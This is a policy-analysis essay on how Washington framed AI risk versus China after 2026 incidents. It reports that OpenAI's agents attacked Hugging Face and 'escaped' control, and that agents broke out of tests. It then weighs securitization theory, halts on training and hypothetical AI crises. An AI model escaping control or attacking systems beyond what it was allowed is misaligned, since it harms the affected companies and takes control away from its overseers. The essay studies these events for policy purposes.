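Congress had started to respond in September. Republican Senator John Kennedy was about to introduce a bill requiring an AI "kill switch", Sanders wanted his ban, and Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their safety bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that no vote was scheduled on any of the three. By 4 December members had produced more bills and drafts, on topics like mandatory incident reports and independent testing, but the Associated Press still saw no consensus on what a law should contain.

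Democrats won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that they will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every Democrat voted for an AI safety bill, it would need four Republican senators to end debate. Overriding a Trump veto would take at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. A modest bill might get the first four. Sanders would have great difficulty winning the rest for his ban, and he would also have to persuade all the Democrats.

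House members are preparing to regulate AI as an industry rather than treat it as an emergency. Lau and colleagues describe a new bipartisan House caucus that wants to curb AI's dangers without giving up American leadership. It plans to investigate malfunctions quickly, using its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. Lau and colleagues also report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was revising the FRONTIER Act, an AI safety bill, to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. These requirements directly address the danger described in Amodei's essay, but they would allow such development to continue.

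Any compromise with the White House might leave out that danger. In March, before the incidents, the administration asked Congress for legislation on child protection, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education about AI. None of these involves keeping advanced systems under control. Owen Daniels, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the Associated Press that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with this list, but that it could be hard to do so and still convince voters that the proposals met all their concerns.

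The fastest-moving bill was about electricity, and it was handled as ordinary politics. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the legislation, which includes protections for customers from the energy costs of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The same 73 votes would be enough to override a veto in the Senate.

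### The Nvidia scandal

In the autumn a spying scandal provided an accidental comparison between the two framings. On 29 October the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials considered a businesswoman close to Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. She had worked for Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore already accused of helping China to obtain restricted chips. Huang acknowledged an affair with her and resigned on 12 November.

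On 16 November, 18 days after the report, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later it put Megaspeed and six other companies on its trade blacklist. The House's Republican Speaker and Democratic leader both supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Nearly five months after the Hugging Face attack, Congress had passed nothing comparable on AI agents.

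The comparison seems to show that Washington still acts faster on fear of China than on fear of AI, but acting against China was also easier. The Commerce Department could use powers it already had, and it may have been working on the rental rule before the scandal. No department has equivalent powers over the training of AI models. Congress also has years of practice in writing chip controls and passes a defence bill every December, so members who wanted to act against China had a text and a deadline.

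Trump's conduct fits neither framing well. He and Vance pressed Nvidia's board to take Huang back, which it did 11 days after he resigned. Bessent said that China could still buy the H200 under licence. Lau and colleagues report that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for the technology company Tencent, which is now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None had shipped by that month, and Nvidia has since stopped H200 shipments to China. Still, like Trump's chip decisions in 2025, the approvals do not suggest an emergency.

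Some Democrats used the scandal to argue for regulating AI companies at home. Senator Elizabeth Warren said Huang's actions showed why he could not be trusted and why Congress had to pass laws "to protect our nation". She used fear of China to argue against letting American companies police themselves, the reverse of how OpenAI had used it in 2025.

### Securitized, managed or absorbed?

The evidence that AI itself was securitized is mostly statements. The heads of the leading companies warned the Security Council, Sanders spoke of an emergency, and Trump assigned the subject to his intelligence chief. In polls, most Americans said they wanted a slower pace. These amount to several securitizing moves and considerable moral support. But nearly every federal measure required the president's agreement, and he rejected the claim. By early December, no government had adopted an extraordinary measure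 against AI. AI was therefore not securitized under the three-step test.

The view that AI was absorbed into the rivalry with China has better support. Trump and Bessent answered questions about safety by talking about the race, and the Justice Department prepared for foreign attackers. But if the strong form of this view were right, the incidents should have led to more confrontation. Instead, Trump met Xi repeatedly, set up an incident channel with him and called their September summit one of "Friendship, Strength, and Success". The race was also only one of his reasons for resisting strict rules. When he told Fox News what kind of regulation he would refuse, he talked about lost trillions, not Chinese power.

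The responses fit best with treating AI as a manageable risk. Auditors, incident channels and safety standards are all based on the assumption that development will continue and that careful people can keep it safe. Even Amodei's proposals are mostly based on it. Rivalry with China helped Trump justify keeping these measures cheap and voluntary, so the third reading describes the limits of the response better than the response itself.

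Calling this risk management may overstate the federal government's role, since it has left most of the work to the companies whose agents escaped. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House announced on 3 December that the six signatories would hire external auditors by the end of the month and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The accord has no penalty for missing either date.

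## Which conditions favour each framing after a crisis?

Eleven weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, the White House could promise external auditors for AI companies partly because auditing is a familiar practice. Anyone who wanted to limit AI training and inspect for compliance would first have had to work out how to do the inspections. In his 1984 book on American federal policy, the political scientist John Kingdon explained why this matters. He used "policy window" to mean the short period when a recognized problem, a workable solution and favourable politics come together.

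In *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, Cairney (2018) explains that officials' attention can jump to a new problem quickly, but a major proposal takes years to become practical and acceptable, so its supporters have to prepare it in advance. Kingdon compared them to surfers waiting for a big wave. Cairney also distinguishes uncertainty, a lack of knowledge, from ambiguity, when people can understand a problem in more than one way. METR's investigators could reduce the uncertainty about Hugging Face by counting the agents that took part, but a count could not resolve the ambiguity over whether the main problem was AI escaping control or one company's poor security.

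In a 2009 article on "crisis exploitation", the use of a crisis to gain support for a leader or a policy, Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and Allan McConnell studied how people fight over this ambiguity. People argue about how serious the event is, what caused it and who is to blame. Some call it a mishap that requires no change. Others see it as an attack on sound arrangements, or as proof that the arrangements were bad. Leaders in office tend to blame causes outside their control, while their opponents tend to blame the government's mistakes. A president who had loosened the rules on AI would therefore have a reason to blame a foreign country after a disaster.

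Both theories are easier to apply after the event than before it. A scholar can explain a law's passage by saying that the window was open, or its failure by saying that something was missing. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's framework, but only 334 whose abstracts mentioned applying it. Boin and his colleagues drew their suggestions from fifteen cases.

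Neither theory predicts whether Americans will blame AI or China. Seven conditions seem likely to matter, but the general claim about each is inferred from a handful of past cases, some of which count against it.

### Who caused the harm, and did anyone intend it?

Americans will probably fear AI itself more when an American developer seems to have caused the harm, and China more when the system at fault is Chinese. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents led most people to argue about OpenAI and AI, which supports the first half of this claim.

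An older parallel is the partial meltdown of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Although the Cold War was still going on, Americans argued about reactors and regulators, not about the Soviet Union. A presidential commission criticized the plant's operator and the federal regulator, and the industry set up a body to inspect its own plants. After the far worse accident at Chernobyl in 1986, American nuclear companies could say that Soviet reactors had a different design. The comparison is only suggestive, because the accidents differed in many other ways. The claim that a domestic accident favours presenting the technology as the threat would be wrong if an American AI system caused a disaster and more people blamed China than the developer.

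Whether the harm was intended probably matters too. A deliberate attack is likely to favour the China-as-threat framing, while an accident is likely to favour the AI-as-threat framing. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that official texts about threats tend to name a clear antagonist, whereas texts about risks often name none.

Speakers can also cast someone as the enemy. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, found that American firms adopt Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. The Select Committee titled its press release *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The report does argue that Beijing wants to make other countries dependent, but the word "addicted" also makes an ordinary purchase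 sound like the work of an enemy.

The strongest evidence against the claim about intention comes from December 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI*, the *New York Times* reported on 4 December that hackers linked to China had probably breached several American agencies with the help of AI. They used Artex, a tool that automates attacks. A Chinese engineer had released it that summer for cyberdefence, and hackers had adapted it.

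This story had a foreign antagonist and advanced AI, and the victims included the FBI. Trump replied, "We spy on China, they spy on us." A foreign antagonist therefore isn't enough. The president must also think it has done something rivals don't normally do to each other, and he evidently regards spying as normal. A lethal attack might change his answer, but nobody can know that from this case, because no one died.

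### Who speaks first, and what is ready?

The first person to explain a crisis with authority should have an advantage, because later speakers have to replace an explanation people already believe. The events of July 2026 fit this. Only four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, so a rumour about Chinese hackers had little time to spread.

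Other cases contradict the claim that whoever speaks first prevails. The atomic scientists gave the public an account of the bomb within months of Hiroshima but still lost. In January 2025, Andreessen and Schumer compared DeepSeek's release to Sputnik before Trump had said much about it, but chip policy eventually followed Trump's view. Speaking first therefore seems to matter less than having the power to decide, though it may matter more when investigators cannot quickly establish the facts.

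Speakers also compete for attention. On the day of the report about Artex, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, warned against letting AI systems improve themselves without human oversight, according to Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). Someone reading the news that evening could have become more afraid of either China or AI.

There is better evidence that governments prefer measures they can adopt immediately, which currently favours the China-as-threat framing. After the Nvidia scandal, the Commerce Department took only 18 days to issue a new chip rule under existing powers. The House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner have also prepared for the next alarm with a report containing about ten pages of recommendations, including an American alternative to cheap Chinese models, a way to find out where Chinese models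 are running, and penalties for copying American models' capabilities.

The report uses the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE as its precedent. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned that their equipment endangered American networks, but the warning alone changed little. Small rural carriers kept buying the equipment because it was affordable and worked, and years later Congress had to pay to remove it. Still, the long dispute left officials with laws and habits that they could apply to DeepSeek.

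Washington has far fewer tools for dealing with an American AI system that escapes control. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Trump's Super Intelligence Force is working on ways to report incidents, but it is not a regulator and cannot compel anyone to use them. The main federal body for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart, even though American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers one.

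When the Three Mile Island accident happened, the US government already had a nuclear regulator that could withhold operating licences, and the regulator did so for months. If Congress gave an agency similar power over AI training before a disaster, the agency could stop a company's work without waiting for a new law.

The evidence suggests that a prepared measure has a much better chance of being adopted than an improvised one, at least when the president doesn't oppose it. The claim would be refuted if a government improvised a halt to AI training in the weeks after a disaster while ready-made export controls went unused. Preparation does not guarantee success, however. No government adopted the Acheson–Lilienthal report's proposal, which was ready in March 1946, or the emergency powers over Chinese AI that Moolenaar asked for in January 2025.

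### Who would pay?

Leaders will probably prefer the framing whose remedies cost their own supporters less, which puts the AI-as-threat framing at a disadvantage. A halt to AI training would hurt American AI companies, their investors and anyone whose pension depends on their shares. Chip controls, which are aimed at China, put much of the cost on Chinese buyers.

Strict measures against China can also be expensive for Americans. Nvidia loses sales when the government tightens chip controls, and Trump repeatedly loosened them. Banning Chinese models throughout the economy would force many firms to pay more for software. Congress has banned them only on government devices, which costs firms little. High costs at home therefore seem to favour treating either AI or China as a manageable risk.

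OpenAI's costly pauses in 2026 are the main exception. But its executives may have feared lawsuits or stricter laws more than the lost time, so the pauses don't show that they ignored cost. A vote in which Congress chose an expensive halt over cheap audits when both were ready would be better evidence against the claim.

### How leaders see the rival

Leaders will probably be more willing to treat AI as a shared danger when they feel secure about the balance of power. Sears made the stability of that balance one of his three variables. The 1963 test ban fits this pattern, because by then neither the United States nor the Soviet Union needed another atmospheric test to deter the other.

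A leader can feel ahead of a rival without feeling secure. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent said that China was probably "many years behind" in chips, according to Reuters. In the same interview he called the American lead in AI the best defence against Chinese models. His confidence seems to have been a reason to keep the lead, much as the atomic monopoly was for some officials in 1946. The claim that secure leaders are more willing to compromise is more plausible if "secure" means that they would feel safe even after the rival caught up. Scholars would need to find out what leaders believed before a crisis, or they could call any leader who compromised "secure".

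The AI-as-threat framing should also be easier to accept when a rival government describes the danger in the same way. A senator can more readily support a limit on AI if Chinese leaders also say they fear losing control of it. The two governments now use similar language in places. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese accounts of their September agreement, both of which promise talks "to exchange views on risks and benefits". The accounts use different names for the technology, though. The White House said that the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text calls it AI.

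Chinese officials also describe dangers that Americans do not share. Chen Yixin, the state security minister, listed six risks from AI in September. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that the first was that people could use AI to spread rumours and harmful information, threatening China's political and ideological security. An American who read only that passage would probably conclude that Beijing feared losing control of its citizens.

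In the failed Baruch negotiations, the American and Soviet delegates both said they wanted to free the world from atomic weapons, so shared language is not enough. Admitting an embarrassing failure might help, as the Soviet Union did after Chernobyl. Soviet authorities said nothing publicly for two days, until Swedish monitors had picked up the radiation. In August 1986, however, Soviet experts gave a meeting in Vienna a surprisingly detailed account of the accident. The account still concealed some of the reactor's flaws, but it was more convincing than another speech about peace would have been. A month later, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to report nuclear accidents whose radiation could cross a border, and the United States and the Soviet Union both signed it.

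### Four hypothetical crises

Suppose that in 2027 an AI system shuts down hospital computers in several American states for a week, and forty patients die. The cases in the table differ only in what caused the shutdown. In all of them, Trump is president and Democrats control Congress. The predictions are all uncertain inferences.

| Crisis | Who responds | Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
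| An American laboratory loses control of a system | Public | Most people blame the developer and want compulsory safety rules | More people blame China than the developer |
| | Congress | Both chambers pass compulsory testing and incident reports | Neither passes them within a year, or both pass a ban on superintelligence |
| | President | He punishes the company but refuses a national halt | He orders other developers to stop training |
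| | Beijing | It blames American recklessness and calls for human control of AI | It avoids the subject, or leaves the AI dialogue |
| A Chinese laboratory loses control of a system | Public | More people blame China than AI in general | More people blame AI in general |
| | Congress | It restricts Chinese models in critical infrastructure first | It first places new duties on American developers |
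| | President | He restricts Chinese models but keeps talking to Xi | He ends the dialogue, or proposes a joint limit on training |
| | Beijing | It plays down the accident at first, then tightens its own rules | It gives Washington a full account within two days |
| A Chinese state attack uses AI | Public | Support for retaliation rises more than support for slower AI | Support for slower AI rises more |
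| | Congress | It passes sanctions or tighter chip controls within six months | It passes neither |
| | President | He retaliates openly | He treats the deaths as a normal result of spying |
| | Beijing | It denies responsibility and accuses the United States of hacking | It admits that its agencies took part |
| The origin is unclear | Public | Republicans suspect China more often than Democrats do | The parties hardly differ |
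| | Congress | It funds cyberdefence but leaves AI law alone until investigators name a culprit | It passes sanctions or a halt to training before then |
| | President | He avoids accusing Xi while relations are good | He accuses Beijing before his agencies reach a conclusion |
| | Beijing | It denies involvement and offers talks but little data | It lets foreign investigators examine Chinese systems |

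If an American laboratory lost control of an AI system, President Trump would probably refuse a national halt, because he already refused to slow down after the incidents of 2026. But nobody died in those incidents. One that killed forty people might alarm his supporters enough to change his mind, or persuade enough members of Congress to override him.

The framing after the crisis with a Chinese laboratory is harder to predict because the harm would be accidental, which favours presenting AI as the threat, but would come from China, which favours presenting China as the threat. Congress would probably give more weight to the system's origin, because it already has proposals for restricting Chinese models. If Beijing explained the accident promptly, the two governments could instead begin with a rule on reporting dangerous systems, as governments did after Chernobyl. The two governments have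 an incident channel, but Lee and Hedlin warn that neither country's companies currently supply the information it would need.

The December report on the Artex breaches partly tests the case in which China attacks. A Chinese embassy spokesman rejected the accusation as "politically motivated disinformation", according to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, called the breaches "a call to action" and wanted the administration to rebuild the federal cybersecurity agency. Beijing's response fits the prediction, and Thompson's is at least compatible with it. Trump's does not support the prediction that he would retaliate. If he were equally dismissive after forty deaths, that would be strong evidence against the claim that a deliberate attack favours the China-as-threat framing.

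A crisis of unclear origin may be the most likely of the four. In *Dark models*, Kang Lee (2026) argues that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. Knowing that an attacker used the tool Artex, for example, does not identify the attacker. The FBI said in November that researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet, and that intruders using the tool had sometimes gained privileged access in under three hours. In its alert, the FBI did not blame China for the breaches of American agencies. Microsoft had seen a China-aligned group use Artex against hundreds of organizations, but Gulf News notes that this does not show the group was responsible for those breaches.

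Americans faced a similar puzzle in 2001, when letters containing anthrax killed five people shortly after the attacks of 11 September. Some officials and commentators suspected Iraq or al-Qaeda. In 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, held up a vial of imitation anthrax at the United Nations to illustrate the danger from Iraq, though he did not accuse Iraq of sending the letters. The United States invaded Iraq later that year. The FBI eventually concluded that an American scientist at an army laboratory had sent the letters, and closed the case in 2010. The letters did not cause the war by themselves, but the case suggests that when nobody knows who is responsible, people first suspect existing enemies, and that the culprit may be identified too late to affect the response.

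### Does the rivalry decide the outcome anyway?

A sceptic could argue that most of these conditions are details, because the United States and China were rivals before any AI disaster and will interpret the next one as rivals. On this view, American officials will worry that a slowdown would help China if American AI fails, and will blame China if Chinese AI fails. The sceptic can cite how quickly American officials gave up on international control of the atomic bomb in 1946, and Trump's argument in 2026 that the United States had to win the race. This theory also has the advantage of needing only one condition instead of seven.

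The same rivals have responded differently to different dangers, which is the main difficulty for the view that rivalry always keeps states from addressing shared dangers. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline and a test ban within a year of nearly going to war over Cuba. They signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and the convention on nuclear accidents in 1986. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules, and three days later Trump and Xi agreed that humans should take part in decisions about major military operations.

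The sceptic can answer that these agreements required little sacrifice. The test ban let both sides keep testing underground, and the Soviet Union broke the ban on biological weapons. This is a good answer, but it weakens the theory to the claim that rivalry limits how much governments will sacrifice for a shared danger, while other conditions affect which measures they adopt within that limit. The historical cases fit this weaker version better than the original.

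The cases of restraint also don't prove that speeches caused it. Leaders might have agreed to the hotline because they had just been terrified, regardless of how anyone described the threat. Isolating the effect of framing would require comparing different accounts of the same event during the same rivalry. DeepSeek's release comes closest, since Schumer and Trump described the same Chinese model differently on the same day. Their different reactions show that the rivalry doesn't determine what every politician will say, but not that Trump's words changed anyone else's mind, because he already had the power to set chip policy.

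The framing may also depend on the state of US-China relations at the time of the crisis, which can change faster than the underlying rivalry. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that "we are never going to have a problem" as long as both of them were in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. If a Chinese AI system shut down American hospitals the week before the truce expired, Trump would have a reason to call it an accident to protect the talks. He might call the same failure an attack if it happened a month later, after the truce had collapsed.

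## Should AI be treated as a security emergency at all?

A president can choose whether to call an AI failure an emergency, as well as whether to call it an accident or an attack. Wæver would usually advise against calling it an emergency. He preferred desecuritization, which means returning an issue to ordinary politics, partly because emergencies leave little time for argument. In *Symposium introduction*, written with Floyd, Loader and colleagues, Roe contrasts the deliberation of normal politics with the "silence and speed" of securitized politics. For example, if intelligence officials told Congress that China was three months from superintelligence, a senator who asked to see an American laboratory's safety tests might seem to be helping China.

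Emergencies also give governments powers that can outlast the danger. In the same collection, the legal scholar Fiona de Londras describes Resolution 1373, which the UN Security Council adopted 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It required every member state to change its criminal law to stop the financing of terrorism, and these changes had no end date. The UN's new counterterrorism bodies had temporary mandates, but the UN has always renewed them.

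Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells list secrecy among the measures that governments can justify by presenting something as a threat. Secrecy would be especially harmful in AI, because outsiders often discover what has gone wrong. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed the attack on its systems, and METR later reported on it. If the agents involved had belonged to a classified programme, the government might have suppressed both reports.

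Wæver also warned that the language of security encourages people to think in terms of "us" and "them" and to overlook their own part in a problem. He was writing about pollution, but the warning also fits Bessent, who blamed Chinese models for AI attacks after a summer of attacks involving American models.

But these are only tendencies. E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security* cites the Copenhagen School's view that desecuritization is preferable "in the abstract", which leaves room for exceptions.

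### When could an emergency be just?

Floyd thinks some emergency measures are morally justified, such as drastic action against a highly lethal epidemic. Her theory of just securitization adapts the principles philosophers use to judge wars, and *Just Initiation of Securitization* (Floyd 2019) sets out part of it. Her 2016 definition of securitization included ordinary measures, but her moral theory covers only exceptional ones. The threat doesn't have to come from an enemy. In E-International Relations' *Interview*, she points out that governments fully securitized Covid-19, so an AI system that nobody had ordered to do harm could also qualify.

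Floyd sets five conditions for starting an emergency. The table applies them to a binding halt on training the most capable AI systems and to a crash national programme to outpace China. These applications are inferences from her criteria, not her own verdicts.

| Floyd's criterion | Halt on training | Crash programme |
|---|---|---|
| Just reason: a real threat is sufficiently likely to destroy the referent object or its essential character | AI would probably escape human control if training continued | China would probably use AI to dominate the United States |
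| Just referent: the referent object must serve basic human needs | Human beings qualify automatically | A country qualifies if it meets its people's basic needs and respects those of outsiders |
| Right intention: the actor sincerely wants to protect it | Fails if a leading company mainly wants to stop its competitors catching up | Fails if the supporters mainly want subsidies or fewer rules |
| Proportionality: the expected good of removing the threat exceeds the expected harm | The harm includes delayed medicines and intrusive inspections | The harm includes a greater risk of war and of losing control |
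| Chance of success: better prospects than less harmful alternatives | Depends on whether other countries join and inspectors can check them | Depends on whether the United States can stay ahead and control what it builds |

An emergency that meets all five conditions is permissible but not compulsory. If officials declare one, they must aim their measures only at the threat, choose the least harmful ones that work, and respect certain human rights. They could not use a halt on the largest training runs to justify banning small medical models, or a crash programme to justify an unrelated favour to AI companies. They must end a just emergency once the threat has gone, and an unjust one immediately.

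### Which premise decides each verdict?

The case for a halt depends mainly on how likely AI is to escape human control. The incidents of 2026 showed that AI agents can break out of tests, but not that a more capable system would probably threaten human survival. Published estimates vary widely. *AI going rogue?*, a review by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), cites one paper arguing that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 and another suggesting that AI systems built on language models could reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 0.05 per cent.

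Floyd asks what the available evidence supports, so a government could act justly and later turn out to have been wrong. But it would still have to decide how probable a threat must be to justify emergency measures. Proportionality helps little, because a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone alive amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, which would outweigh almost any harm from a halt. If the required probability were very low, the theory would permit emergency measures against many speculative dangers.

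Even someone who accepts the danger could reject a US-only halt, since developers elsewhere could continue. Congress has not yet tried compulsory testing, which would do less harm and might work as well. On present evidence, a national halt therefore probably fails Floyd's fifth criterion. A halt that China joined and inspectors could verify would be much more likely to pass.

Whether the crash programme is justified depends first on whether China is likely to gain lasting dominance through AI. For Floyd, the threat would not have to be lethal, because losing self-government would destroy the country's essential character. Ordinary spying would fall well short of that. There is little evidence that Beijing is seeking such dominance through AI, so the programme currently lacks a just reason, and Floyd holds that no other criterion can be satisfied without one.

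Better evidence about China would not be enough to justify a crash programme, because the United States would also need to control whatever it built. If it probably could not, the programme would endanger the country it was meant to protect. The danger of losing control therefore supports a halt and counts against a crash programme. Someone who is confident that engineers can control superintelligence, but fears that China will soon have it, should favour the crash programme and oppose the halt.

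The two emergencies would also end differently. Governments could lift a halt once independent testers showed that the systems could be controlled. A race with China would have a less clear end, because China would still be a rival after the United States had built its system. De Londras's account of counterterrorism suggests that governments would be slow to declare either emergency over.

### Who speaks for humanity?

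Floyd's theory leaves out the traditional just war requirement that a legitimate authority declare the war. She wants the theory to cover groups other than states, and she thinks the criteria of just referent and right intention already guard against emergencies declared for selfish reasons. Hobson and Corry give a reason to doubt that these criteria are enough when the referent object is humanity.

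A reply to Sears warns that "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity" could use existential security to extend its power. It points out that people who claimed to speak for humanity have often excluded others as "savages". Treating humanity as a single group also hides that some people create far more of the danger than others, and some are far more exposed to it.

Suppose the United States and China agreed, in the name of humanity, to ban any AI more capable than the systems they already had. Indian and Brazilian developers would have to stay behind permanently, although neither government had consulted them.

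Hobson and Corry also object to treating distant risks as immediate threats, because governments could then take exceptional measures against anything that might someday become dangerous. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which considers constant global surveillance as a way to stop anyone from using a devastating technology.

A defender of Sears can reply that AI may endanger every country, including those with little power. An AI that killed everyone would kill Indians and Brazilians even if they had no part in writing a treaty, so they might want both a limit on AI and a say in setting it. They would have even less influence over a race between two nations. But Sears thought that nothing could work until a few great powers agreed, and those powers would be well placed to write the rules in their own favour. Governments could reduce this problem by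 giving other countries votes and inspectors, though this would probably slow negotiations.

### Do warnings of catastrophe distort policy?

Bareis and colleagues argue that stories about an AI catastrophe are already shifting power and locking in policy. They searched two academic databases in September 2024 and narrowed 233 results to 81 peer-reviewed papers. Almost none of these discussed what an uncontrollable AI would depend on, such as chips, investment and the companies that own the infrastructure. Many gave probabilities or dates, which Bareis and colleagues think make speculation look precise and give the people speculating the standing of experts.

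On power, they raise the familiar concern that talk of a future machine takeover distracts politicians from present problems, such as the dominance of a few technology companies or AI that helps police target vulnerable groups.

The claim about lock-in rests on a few examples rather than on the 81 papers. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's extinction warning to the European Parliament. A year later Bengio was chairing a working group on the Commission's code of practice for AI. These examples show that people who warned of extinction gained access to policymakers, but they don't show that Europe could no longer change course.

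The American examples are weaker. The Center for AI Safety helped draft a California bill that would have required safety tests, but the governor vetoed it, so the requirement never took effect. Bareis and colleagues also say that the ties between Thiel, Andreessen and Vance moved existential risk to the centre of American policy. This seems backwards, at least for Thiel and Vance, who have both warned about the dangers of regulation.

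Their criticism of the academic papers is more convincing, but a danger can be real even when the arguments for it are bad. Their search for papers also predates the incidents of 2026 and excludes the blogs and books where much of the debate takes place. Governments don't always have to choose between addressing present and future harms. An auditor who checks whether an AI agent can break into other companies' systems protects those companies today, and might also discover a system that nobody can control.

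### Governing AI as a risk

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend a risk-based approach and hope AI will eventually become part of ordinary politics. Officials could then plan for the long term, and governments could cooperate without first deciding which of them was the enemy. Many useful rules for AI have precedents in other industries.

| Rule for AI developers | Ordinary precedent |
|---|---|
| Report serious incidents | Drug companies report dangerous side effects |
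| Pass independent tests before release | Regulators approve new medicines and aircraft designs |
| Hold a licence that a regulator can suspend | Nuclear power stations need operating licences |
| Compensate people whom a system harms | Manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products |

None of these rules depends on the public believing that AI could end human life. A senator who fears extinction and one who fears fraud could vote for the same tests, which makes a majority easier to form.

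Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells acknowledge that managing AI as a permanent risk could make people feel permanently insecure and lead them to monitor their own behaviour. Roe cautions in his essay on Floyd that legislatures can deliberate slowly and still adopt harmful policies. A licensing agency could become intrusive, or protect large companies from smaller competitors that cannot afford the paperwork. But people it harmed could at least challenge it in court and ask Congress to change the law, both of which are harder once a government has invoked national survival.

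A more serious weakness of the risk-based approach is that it works best when people can learn from small failures. If the first major failure were sudden and irreversible, nobody could improve the rules afterwards.

### Is ordinary politics too slow?

Ordinary regulators can act quickly if they already have the power. In March 2019 the American aviation regulator used its existing powers to ground the Boeing 737 MAX three days after the aircraft's second fatal crash, and kept it grounded for 20 months. An AI agency with similar powers could suspend a training run overnight, and the suspension would be an ordinary measure by Floyd's 2016 standard.

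But the regulator had let the aircraft keep flying after its first crash, and 157 people died in a second crash less than five months later. An AI agency might not get a second chance, so it would have to act on failed tests and near misses, when the company could still plausibly say that nothing terrible had happened.

Declaring an emergency does not guarantee a fast response either. Trump resisted strict federal measures after the Hugging Face attack, and he would also have had to agree to declare an emergency.

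Ordinary politics could still fail if AI began improving itself faster than testers could examine it. Floyd argues in *When is securitization morally required* that securitization can become a duty, but only as a last resort. Elsewhere, Floyd cautions that the last-resort principle is useful only if scholars agree on what counts as a viable alternative. A legislature could settle part of that question in advance by naming the test results that would trigger a halt and the evidence that would end it.

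Preparation would also answer an objection from Loader, a criminologist. He points out that Floyd's criteria require officials to gather evidence and compare possible futures, but the point of declaring an emergency is that there is no time for this. Officials are much more likely to apply the criteria if they have done most of this work before the crisis.

### Can a theory of threat construction guide the choice?

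Rataj, in a thesis on Floyd's theory, reports Floyd's complaint that scholars who study only how people construct threats cannot give decision-makers strategic advice. Wæver's warnings, for example, cover the harm of treating an issue as an emergency but not the harm of not doing so.

Securitization theory is still useful once a government has estimated how dangerous AI or China is. Loader notes that one can accept a threat as real and still ask how best to interpret and respond to it. Two governments might both estimate a 5 per cent chance that continued training would lead to catastrophe. One could give the power to halt training to an agency that publishes its evidence and answers to a legislature. The other could give it to officials who work in secret and also run the country's leading AI project. Only the first government's citizens could check whether the halt was still necessary.
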